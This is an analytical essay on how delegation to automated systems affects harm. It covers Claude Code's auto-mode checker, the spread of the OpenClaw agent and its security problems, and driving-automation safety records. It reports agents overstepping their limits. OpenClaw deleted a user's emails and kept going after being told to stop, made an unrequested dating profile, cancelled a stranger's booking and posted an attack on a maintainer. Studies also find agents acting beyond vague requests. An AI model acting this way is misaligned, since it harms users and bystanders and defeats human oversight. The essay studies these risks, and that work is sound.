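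Agents seem to handle vague requests by guessing. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,208 versions of 69 operations tasks, most of them vague about the action, the target or both, and ran five agent-model combinations on them with approval turned off. When the agents acted, they touched the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely made them less likely to act. The PocketOS deletion fits this pattern.

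A person at an approval prompt has one advantage here, which is knowing whose files are whose. It is unclear whether people would use that knowledge, because nobody has shown them the actions from Yang and colleagues' study. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, but under easier conditions. During a long coding job, people might well approve deleting a colleague's files, just as the testers approved more obviously dangerous actions.

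### How much more delegation a better check can support

The strongest argument for auto mode is that it misses far fewer harmful actions than the people it replaces. The main objection is that it will lead people to give agents more work and leave them alone for longer. In the simple model of harm, if the checker misses one-eighth as many harmful actions as users did, users could delegate eight times as much hazardous work before total harm returned to its old level.

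This table shows the break-even point under different assumptions. Only the first row compares people and a checker on the same actions. The second and third rows use the rate for people from Anthropic's experiment, and the last row uses the rate from Yan's.

| Kind of hazard | Missed by people | Missed by the checker | Break-even growth in hazardous work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clearly dangerous commands | 86% | 11% | 7.8 times |
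| Anthropic's 52 real cases | 86% (assumed) | 17% | 5.1 times |
| Unstated limits, inattentive users | 86% (assumed) | 54% | 1.6 times |
| Unstated limits, attentive users | 40% (assumed) | 54% | 0.75 times |

In the last row, the checker is worse than the person, so harm rises even if delegation stays the same. Users would have to delegate a quarter less to keep harm from rising. The 1.6 in the third row is uncertain because it depends on Claude Code's 54%. At the ends of that figure's interval, the 1.6 would be about 1.2 or 2.5.

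Real work contains a mixture of these hazards in unknown proportions. If half were clearly dangerous commands and half were actions that broke unstated limits, with inattentive users in both cases, the checker would miss about 33% of them and the break-even point would be 2.7 times.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This doesn't show that hazardous work has passed the 7.8-fold increase that would cancel the gain, because a user could give the agent the same tasks and answer a ninth as many prompts. The 25% rise in pull requests is a better, though still rough, guide to how much more people delegate. If hazardous work also rose by 25%, harm from clearly dangerous commands would fall by about 84%, and harm from unstated limits by about 22% if users were inattentive. On present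 evidence, auto mode probably reduces harm for the typical user who clicks through prompts.

That could change if people start delegating riskier work. A 25% increase in tasks would cancel the whole gain on clearly dangerous commands if the hazardous share also rose about sixfold. Longer unattended runs can also make each mistake worse, an effect the model doesn't include. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests in the morning. If the agent had made a mistake at 11 p.m., it could have built on it for six hours. A platform manager at the healthcare company Garner Health said that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. This also means fewer people might notice something going wrong.

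The same users still hold back some of their riskier work from automatic approval. The Nuro engineer switches to approving each action when Claude reviews a colleague's code. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a payroll and benefits company, checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. The Garner manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, much as the students who used OpenClaw wanted to approve the email. These are good examples of users directing their caution at risk, but Anthropic chose the customers for its own website, and all of them knew how the settings worked. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems, but under the new default, a user has to know this and remember to switch to manual approval.

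Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted in August that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do serious harm.

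This is a better response to the checker's weakness than going back to approval prompts, because it works even when the user hasn't stated the limits. It also lowers the share of delegated work that is hazardous, so people can safely delegate more. The companies in Vorwerck's article already do some of this. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, and Gusto gives its agents narrow permissions before auto mode applies. But these companies have technical staff to set those limits, and someone using a Claude app on a Pro plan usually doesn't.

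## OpenClaw: fast adoption despite security warnings

OpenClaw, the agent whose unapproved email alarmed the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study, lets whoever installs it decide almost entirely what it can access. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025 as free, open-source software. It runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. A language model, often from Anthropic or OpenAI, selects its actions. Depending on what the user connects, OpenClaw can change files, run commands, read and send email, and use online accounts.

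OpenClaw grew slowly until late January. *Agents Unleashed* recounts that a post on the technology news site Hacker News then mentioned it. By January 29 it had over 85,000 stars on GitHub, where developers share code, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). It had 247,000 stars by March 2. By May it had more than 360,000 and was the sixth most-starred project on the site, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

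### How many people use it

A star is a kind of bookmark. Anyone with an account can add one without installing the software, and few people bother to remove it when they stop using something. Stars are therefore a weak measure of use, though they do show when interest was strongest. OpenClaw gained about 5,000 a day between January 29 and March 2. From May to the end of August it gained fewer than 30,000 in total, going by the count of 388,000 in Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?*

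Downloads are a slightly better measure of adoption, because a person who downloads an agent probably means to run it. The Information reported more than 400,000 downloads in one day, probably in late March, close to the record of 500,000 set earlier that month. But Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks such figures, warns that they don't count active users. It describes a coding agent whose daily downloads rose 30- to 50-fold for a week and then immediately fell back, probably because of automated systems.

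Frequent updates would also have inflated OpenClaw's download figures. The project put out 106 releases in 230 days, according to its blog. If 200,000 installations had each downloaded every release, they would have produced about 92,000 downloads a day without any new users.

Counts of running OpenClaw copies differ. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents, cites checks in late March that found about 500,000 installations reachable from the internet. *OpenClaw Rise and Fall*, a post on a personal blog, puts the number running in early April at 135,000. The second figure ought to be larger, since it should include installations that outsiders can't reach. The scans may have counted some machines twice or included abandoned copies, or the blog's estimate may be too low. OpenClaw probably had at least 100,000 users at its peak, but nobody seems to know the number more precisely.

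### The warnings

People who installed OpenClaw during the surge had many chances to learn that it was risky. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, published its warning on January 29. Cisco's security researchers tested an add-on from the project's public library and found that it secretly sent data elsewhere. Around the same time, an OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow told people who couldn't use a command line that "this is far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* advised non-technical users to wait for more mature versions.

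OpenClaw's setup also requires users to acknowledge the risks, and version 2.0 requires the same of scripts that automate the installation, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. Users are therefore approving everything the agent will ever do before they see any of its actions. People often approve dangerous commands even when they can see them, so this prompt probably stops few users.

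Some of the people Shadow had in mind installed OpenClaw anyway. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) notes that OpenClaw's users include people without a computing background. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) quote a user with no coding knowledge who wanted to let OpenClaw open programs and search the web by itself.

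Many users seem to have known about the danger. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026) surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw. On a scale from 1 to 5, their perception of risk averaged 3.18, slightly above the midpoint, while their intention to keep using it averaged 3.90. People who saw more risk tended to distrust the agent more, and those who distrusted it were less keen to continue. Unease had some effect, but on average not enough to outweigh the appeal. The survey left out anyone who had never tried OpenClaw because of the risk.

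Ma and colleagues used a language model to sort by topic 73,093 Reddit posts from January 31 to April 26 in which people described their own experience of OpenClaw. About 10% were mainly about what the agent could access and who controlled that access. Fewer than 3% concerned approvals or other points where a user can intervene, while 13% concerned the agent's resource use and its cost. These users seem to have watched their bills more closely than their permissions, perhaps because they see a bill every month but may never find out about a leak.

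The researchers also read 240 excerpts closely. Users often widened the agent's access, and one was working on giving it a phone number and a debit card. After repeated failures, users tended to switch to another model or ask less of the agent, but rarely stopped delegating. People who give up on a product stop posting about it, so Reddit posts probably make users look more persistent than they were.

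The Information reports that some users bought a separate computer just for OpenClaw because they were worried about security. This precaution protects the files on their main computer, but not an inbox or bank account that the agent can log into.

### What went wrong

OpenClaw's control software should accept connections only from the machine it runs on. Configuration mistakes, cloud hosting and sometimes the user's own choice exposed it to the internet. Techzine reports that scans found tens of thousands of exposed installations in January and hundreds of thousands two months later. According to *ASTELD*, more than 30,000 of those exposed in late March had material security risks, and over 15,000 had known flaws that would let an outsider take control. These figures don't show how often attackers exploited the exposed installations.

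The project had already fixed at least one serious flaw of this kind. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that researchers found in late January and OpenClaw patched shortly before the researchers disclosed it on February 3. But a patch only helps people who install it, and the 15,000 installations suggest that many owners weren't installing fixes for known flaws weeks later.

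In the best-known accident, OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yan recounts that she had told the agent to "confirm before acting" and that it carried on when she told it to stop. Yue's reluctance to let the agent act without her approval should have helped, but she had expressed it as an instruction to the model rather than as a permission setting that the software would enforce.

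In February, a computer science student found that his agent had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening possible matches. He had told the agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents, but had never asked it to look for dates. He said the profile misrepresented him.

### The least hesitant users

The average reluctance that surveys report does little to limit the risky use of a product that anyone can download. Suppose that, out of a million people, 950,000 would never install an agent like OpenClaw, 40,000 would install it and give it one folder, and 10,000 would give it their email, passwords and bank account. Nearly all the serious exposure comes from the last group. It would stay the same even if the 950,000 became twice as wary, but would roughly double if another 10,000 people joined the last group,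 which would hardly change the results of a survey of the whole million.

General reluctance still limits the risk by keeping the boldest group of users small. But these users connect the most accounts and grant the most permissions, so their share of the risk is much larger than their share of the population.

Agents' mistakes can also harm people who never chose to use one. Willison (2026) reports that OpenClaw, trying to get its user into a gym class in Australia, cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list. Willison also describes an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw and published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a charting library he helps maintain. On MoltMatch, at least one profile used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent.

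None of these three people could have protected themselves by being reluctant to delegate. The same is true of anyone whose private messages are in an inbox that a friend has connected to an agent. Users decide how much risk to take based mostly on what they themselves could lose, so even users who judge their own risk correctly will give agents more freedom than is good for everyone.

### Who held back

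An organization's risk similarly depends on its least hesitant employee. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of connecting OpenClaw to the company's systems. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is about one in 23,000. A company in that position can't rely on individual caution, but it can ban the software.

In March, Chinese authorities moved to stop government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers, citing the danger of leaks and unauthorized deletions. The Dutch data protection authority advised caution, and some companies banned it.

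A ban replaces thousands of individual decisions with one, made by someone who is less likely to want the chores done. However, it covers only the machines and accounts an institution controls, so a bank employee can still run OpenClaw at home, perhaps with work messages in a personal inbox. A ban also stops harmless uses.

United Nations University runs OpenClaw in sandboxed workspaces, where administrators can monitor activity and suspend users. Users can still schedule reports and install hundreds of add-ons. The university made one central decision about access, so users don't have to make the right choice themselves.

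Other institutions promoted OpenClaw or built products on it. In the same month as the national restrictions, Shenzhen and other Chinese technology hubs announced subsidies and other measures to build an industry around OpenClaw. Satya Nadella of Microsoft compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was internally testing ClawPilot, its own product based on OpenClaw. These positions may be consistent, since a company can object to employees installing an agent themselves and still test a version it controls. NVIDIA made a similar argument for NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw with software to contain it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* presents this as a way to make agents safer for businesses, though NVIDIA also sells computers that people buy to run them.

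Version 2.0 of OpenClaw, released on August 30, began as an attempt to simplify setup. It searches the computer for AI subscriptions and access keys the user already has, and leaves most configuration until later. The old setup was presumably difficult enough to stop some of the people Shadow warned, and much of that difficulty is now gone.

Help Net Security reports that OpenClaw's setup now requires authentication before putting it on a network, which addresses one cause of the exposed installations. But according to a review in The Register, the sandbox is still off by default, and OpenClaw stores passwords and access keys unencrypted. A newcomer who accepts the defaults therefore gets an agent with few limits on what it can damage.

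### Whether the incidents slowed adoption

Most of the available measures of adoption were still rising in February and early March, which suggests that the warnings and accidents had not frightened many people away.

| 2026 | Warnings, incidents and restrictions | Signs of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Security companies and a maintainer warn users | 85,000 stars |
| February | Serious flaw becomes public; dating profile comes to light | About 5,000 new stars a day |
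| March | China restricts use by state bodies and banks | 247,000 stars; record downloads; search interest peaks |
| April | Anthropic stops subscriptions from covering OpenClaw | Search interest falls sharply |
| May | | A rival agent overtakes it on one platform |

The table can't show how fast OpenClaw would have grown without the incidents. Perhaps it would have grown even faster. The publicity may also have helped it, since people could discover the software through stories about deleted inboxes.

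Price explains April's fall in search interest better than fear does. Many users had been running OpenClaw on Anthropic subscriptions that cost a flat fee of up to $200 a month. Anthropic ended this arrangement on April 4, and *OpenClaw Rise and Fall* estimates that heavy users' costs rose 10 to 50 times. The post attributes the fall almost entirely to price, which is probably too strong, because OpenAI let its own subscribers keep using OpenClaw, and Techzine finds that stars and web traffic had been level since March. Searches also tend to fall once people know what something is.

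Competition is another explanation. By May 10, Hermes Agent, a similar open-source agent from the AI lab Nous Research, was processing 224 billion tokens (small pieces of text) a day on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many AI models. OpenClaw was processing 186 billion, according to The Technology Express' *Hermes Agent Surpasses OpenClaw in AI Agent Usage* (2026). Tokens measure activity better than stars do, but they don't show how many people use an agent, and *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* mentions complaints that Hermes uses more tokens than it needs. OpenRouter's figures also exclude people who run models on their own machines or connect directly to an AI company.

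The Technology Express lists security among OpenClaw's problems, and security concerns may have influenced some of the users who switched to Hermes. But Hermes can also run on a user's own machine and act through messaging services. The people who switched had found an agent they liked better and had not become noticeably more reluctant to delegate.

### Size and release

Most people never installed OpenClaw, so far fewer people used it than could have. It is unclear how much of this was due to unease, because the software was also hard to set up, could be expensive and did chores that many people don't need done. Even if unease explained all of it, OpenClaw would still be a poor result for the size test, because a small minority of people exposed hundreds of thousands of installations, and everyone else's hesitation did nothing to make those installations safer.

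The result of the release test is clearer. Individual users failed it, taking up OpenClaw fastest in the weeks when the news about its safety was worst. Evidence such as a security audit should have come before that surge, but ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) dates the announcement of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits to September 21, ten months after the first release and about six months after downloads peaked. The auditors confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, and the project has fixed those it could act on.

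Institutions did somewhat better. Several restricted OpenClaw while the evidence about its safety was bad, and Microsoft kept its trial in-house. The Chinese subsidies are harder to defend on this test because there was no evidence yet that the software was safer.

People who followed CertiK's advice to wait can now install a version of OpenClaw with the audited flaws repaired, but the agent's judgement remains a problem. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), published in the same month as the audit, tested OpenClaw as installed. OpenClaw completed 42% of the errands and kept the user's trust in 74% of the runs that contained a trap. The researchers' own agent scored higher on both measures, and they had a reason to choose tasks that suited it. Even allowing for that, an agent that fails about a quarter of the runs with a trap shouldn't have unsupervised access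 to an inbox.

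## Driver assistance and driverless taxis

The record of people handing over control is much longer for driving than for software agents. It includes people who hesitated, people who grew careless once they had handed over control, and sellers who told them they could relax. The record is also better for driving, because crashes are hard to hide and US companies must report many of those that involve automation.

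Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. In a Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. In a Level 4 system, such as the taxis run by Alphabet's company Waymo, the car does all the driving without supervision, but only in certain places and conditions. Supervising a Level 2 car is harder in one respect than answering an agent's approval prompts, because the car carries on without approval unless the driver intervenes.

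### Drivers who were supposed to be watching

In April 2024 the US safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation of Autopilot that covered about two million Teslas. NHTSA (2024) had reviewed 956 crashes and excluded about half, for example because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. The remaining 467 included 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In another 145 the car left a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Foreseeable misuse by drivers appears to have contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes.

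For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard would have been visible for five seconds or more in 59 of them, long enough for a car at 65 miles an hour to travel about 480 feet. In 82% of the 135 crashes with usable logs, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had passed the checks Tesla used at the time to confirm they were paying attention.

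These findings cover only crashes, so they don't show how often drivers catch Autopilot's mistakes in time to prevent one. The agency couldn't establish a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags. But the findings are relevant to one doubt about Anthropic's experiment, that its testers had nothing of their own at stake. Drivers using Autopilot were risking their lives, and some still failed to react to something in plain view for five seconds or longer.

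Autopilot's design made supervision harder. In the rival systems that NHTSA tested, a driver could adjust the wheel and lane-centering resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched its steering off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. Cruise control could stay on, so a driver might believe the car was still steering. Of the 55 crashes of this type in the detailed analysis, 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

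NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023, Tesla had already recalled every model with the feature to strengthen the warnings and reduce confusion about which mode was on. When the agency closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, one of the agency's concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and drivers could easily reverse it. The switch to auto mode in Claude Code had a similar weakness for people who already bypassed every prompt.

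In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, attributes drivers' inattention to the monotony of supervising a Level 2 system, which can tire their attention, and to many drivers' excessive trust in the technology. Crash reports from China fit this account. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found that distraction made up 28.7% of the contributing factors in crashes of partly automated cars and 9.8% in crashes of other vehicles. Fatigue was also more common, at 18.5% against 12.1%. The study relied on news stories, though, and reporters may ask more about a driver's phone use when the car was steering itself.

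### What the names promised

NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver isn't in control. Rivals generally choose words such as "assist" or "team". In a 2023 survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. The question grouped several manufacturers' names, including one that contains "assist", so the result can't isolate the effect of Tesla's, but it does suggest that about one person in five misunderstood such systems.

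In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla had broken state law by using "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department adopted the conclusions of an administrative law judge, who had also recommended suspending Tesla's license to sell cars for 30 days. The department instead gave Tesla time to change its marketing. By February 17, 2026, Tesla had dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state, and it had earlier changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that these changes were enough to avoid the suspension.

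The threat to a license seems to have worked, but it came late. The new wording can't correct the beliefs of people who bought their cars under the old names, and the order applied only to marketing in one state.

Meanwhile, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers increasingly preferred Level 2 technology, thought it safer and trusted it more. Some of that trust is probably deserved, because a newer system may well keep its lane better than an older one. But a Level 2 system needs constant supervision however well it steers, and each uneventful month makes it more tempting for drivers to stop watching. In that sense, trust rose faster than the ability that would have justified it, since these cars still couldn't safely drive unsupervised in 2025.

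### Public fear and a million rides a month

Drivers' comfort with robotaxis fell over the same six years. Since 2016, AAA has asked people whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In 2017, 78% said yes, according to Fortune (2017). *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports a rise from 63% in 2018 to 71% in 2019, which AAA linked to widely publicized crashes. The share then fell to 55% in 2022, rose to 68% in 2023 and was 66% in 2024, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*.

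The latest of these figures, reported in My Central Oregon's *AAA*, is 61%, from 2025. That survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the fall since 2024 could be chance. Kelley Blue Book adds that 53% of those surveyed would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) describes a larger survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 71% were uncomfortable with the idea.

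Waymo grew quickly anyway. Its cars drove roughly 120 million miles without a human driver in 2025 and another 100 million in the first half of 2026. In September they completed 1,528,823 rides in California, a record for the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If each rider took three trips that month, there were about 510,000 riders, or 1.3% of the state's population. A taxi company can therefore expand for years while most of the public stays afraid, much as OpenClaw spread through a small minority.

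Familiarity may reduce the fear. Bishop reports that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. But people who were comfortable to begin with were more likely to try one.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with people's

*Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. It found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury than human drivers would have had, 86% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 90% fewer that caused serious or fatal injury. The last figure is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 78% to 100%.

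For the human side of the comparison, the researchers used police-reported crashes and traffic counts from the four counties where Waymo drove most. They estimated how often people crash on surface streets at each hour and on each day of the week, then weighted those rates to match where and when Waymo drove. The weighting matters because Waymo does a lot of its driving late at night, when people crash more. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) puts the fleet's share of overnight miles at four times the average driver's.

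The weighting raised the expected human crash rate by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71, depending on the type of crash. Without it, Waymo's 82% advantage on injuries would have been between 69% and 75%. The adjustment favors Waymo, but it is fair if a robotaxi ride at 2 a.m. replaces a trip that a person would have driven at that hour.

The human rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the study doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low". The newness of Waymo's cars seems to explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for human-driven cars in general, and 90% lower than for the latest models with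 modern driver assistance.

Scanlon and his coauthors work for Waymo, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is one such check, done for IIHS. Companies have to report scrapes that most drivers wouldn't report to the police, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. On that basis, Waymo had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The researchers didn't adjust for time of day, which probably made Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo's rate was only 35% below the human rate in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 3% *higher*, although the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

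Driverless cars' injury figures look better partly because nobody was inside 31 of the 64 cars, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the more serious crashes in federal reports from several driverless fleets with those of human drivers. Someone was injured in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had people in it. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between 66% and 28%. They explain less of the fall in airbag deployments, which should depend more on the force of the impact than on how many people were inside.

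The companies also write the reports. Jang found that in at least 20 of the 112 driverless crashes where the form recorded an airbag deployment, the written account did not mention it. An analyst who relied on the accounts alone would have judged those crashes too minor to count. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment.

None of these studies provides much evidence about deaths. At the human rate, the 50 million miles in the IIHS study would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes, so cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes. Waymo accepts that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison.

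### Whether hesitation delayed a safer option

If Waymo's cars are this much safer, people who hold them back may be causing injuries. This argument depends on whether public fear limited the rollout and on what people would have known at the time.

Riders' fear probably wasn't the main limit on the spread of driverless taxis. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo began gradually giving them access. This suggests a shortage of cars more than of willing passengers.

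Permits don't explain much of the delay either. Arizona regulates driverless cars more lightly than California, and Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but it drove only 74,000 driverless miles there that year, compared with 20.9 million in 2024. By June 2026 it had driven far more miles in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area combined than in Phoenix, despite California's stricter rules. The technology and its cost seem to have mattered more. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* cites Waymo's figure of under $20,000 for the hardware on each of its newest vehicles, which entered service in February 2026.

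Public fear has had more effect through companies and politicians. Teoh and colleagues attribute the end of two driverless programs to one crash each. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. After Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, city supervisor Jackie Fielder asked the state to let residents vote on whether to allow driverless cars in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

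A rough calculation shows how many injury crashes could result from delaying robotaxis. Waymo's own safety page, with data through June 2026, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. At those rates, replacing 100 million miles of human driving would prevent about 310 injury crashes. But Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. If it takes 200 million robotaxi miles to replace 100 million miles of human driving, the number of crashes prevented falls to about 243. It falls further if passengers would otherwise have taken a train, and Teoh and colleagues warn that enough extra traffic could reverse the benefit.

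This calculation uses evidence that nobody had when the first cities were deciding. An early comparison of Waymo with human drivers covered 7.1 million miles. At the human rate on Waymo's page, that distance would produce 1.5 crashes with serious injuries, so cars no safer than human drivers would have had more than a one in five chance of causing none. The public also had trouble telling Waymo and Cruise apart, and caution about Cruise proved right.

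People are still right to be cautious about untested systems. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track. It crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver. A general fear of self-driving cars would be justified for this system, though not for Waymo's.

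In the statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, the association of state highway safety officials, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record. This criticism is fair today in cities where Waymo has a long record. Refusing to ride there is mostly disuse, and it probably leads to some injuries. The criticism is weaker when applied to 2020, when waiting did little harm because there were few driverless cars to ride in.

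### What carries over to software agents

The problem with supervision carries over most directly to agents, because a Level 2 car and an agent with approval prompts both depend on a person to catch rare failures in a system that usually works. Waymo removed the supervisor and restricted where its cars could go. The nearest software equivalent is an automated checker combined with narrow permissions. But people who use an agent in auto mode still decide what it can access, whereas Waymo chooses the streets for its cars.

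The evidence about safety is much harder to reproduce for software agents. Federal rules have required companies to report driverless crashes since 2021, and California also collects mileage from companies that test there. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used that mileage to estimate 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles, though its incidents include near misses and some from outside the state. No comparable source gives the number of tasks that software agents perform, and Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions had the same gap. Even for cars, compulsory incident reports aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, and Waymo was the only company that published enough data for IIHS to calculate a rate.

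Many of an agent's errors are never recorded as incidents. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, but an agent may leak a file without anyone noticing.

Even with full reporting, an agent's record would be a less reliable guide than Waymo's to future performance. Waymo does one job, and its past miles resemble its next ones fairly closely. Even in driving, location matters a great deal. In Waymo's research, human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. An agent may rename photographs and then change a live database, so a user could learn very little about its performance on either task from an average across all its tasks.

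AI agents can spread faster than driverless taxis because software can be copied, and this difference matters most for how much time researchers and regulators have to respond. Waymo needed about six years to expand from its first public service to 14 cities, because each new area required more cars. During those years, researchers could compare its crashes with human drivers', and regulators could stop a company like Cruise. OpenClaw went from obscurity to hundreds of thousands of downloads a day in about two months, and its developer needed no license to release it. Software fixes can spread just as fast, but some work only if users switch them on, as with the Autopilot recall.

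### The four tests

Reluctance to use supervised driving systems fails the test of size, because drivers came to want more of this automation while the regulator was finding that they didn't supervise it properly. Reluctance to ride in driverless taxis is large, and it passes the test for individuals. But it has had much less effect on the number of driverless miles, which depended on how many cars Waymo could put on the road.

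Between 2019 and 2025, people grew more comfortable with cars that need their constant attention and less comfortable with robotaxis. The insurance data suggest that, for Waymo at least, the risks would justify the opposite shift. However, the surveys asked about self-driving cars in general, and it makes sense for people to be wary when they don't know which company's car will arrive.

In supervised driving, personal danger doesn't reliably keep people attentive, and a driver who isn't watching can pass the system's own attention checks. The evidence doesn't include a catch rate to compare with the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment. Passengers in a driverless taxi don't have to supervise the driving, so reluctance can protect them only before they get in.

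Drivers became less cautious with Level 2 systems as they got used to them, despite crashes that NHTSA found dating back to 2018. The recall came only at the end of 2023. Fear of driverless cars has followed the evidence loosely at best. It rose by 13 points before the Cruise crash and fell slightly in the first survey after it. Institutions followed the evidence more closely. Cruise stopped its driverless service in the month of the crash, and Waymo drove most of its miles after the first favorable comparisons with human drivers.

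## How sellers build trust, and what they disclose about safety

Sellers of AI agents have subtler ways to make people comfortable with a product than calling a driver-assistance system "Autopilot". *The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption* (April 2026), a guide for businesses, collects many of them. It was published by Wharton Human-AI Research, part of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and Science Says, which turns academic research into marketing advice. The guide starts from the view that agents already work and that "the main barriers to adoption are now psychological". People have to believe that an agent is competent, trust it with sensitive information and give up some control.

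The launch post, Science Says' *The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption*, gives the example of someone who could have an agent book a whole trip to Rome but worries that it will choose a bad hotel. It calls such worries "legitimate doubts" and blames them for slow adoption. Stefano Puntoni, a Wharton marketing professor who worked on the guide, mentions the harder decisions of whether to give an agent sensitive files and whether to let it make payments. Withholding that kind of access is probably the best protection users have, and the guide is partly meant to persuade them to grant it.

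These techniques help users if agents are as good as the guide assumes, because much of users' hesitation is then disuse. If agents are worse than that, the techniques will produce misuse. It therefore matters whether each technique gives users any information about how reliable an agent is.

### Sorting the advice

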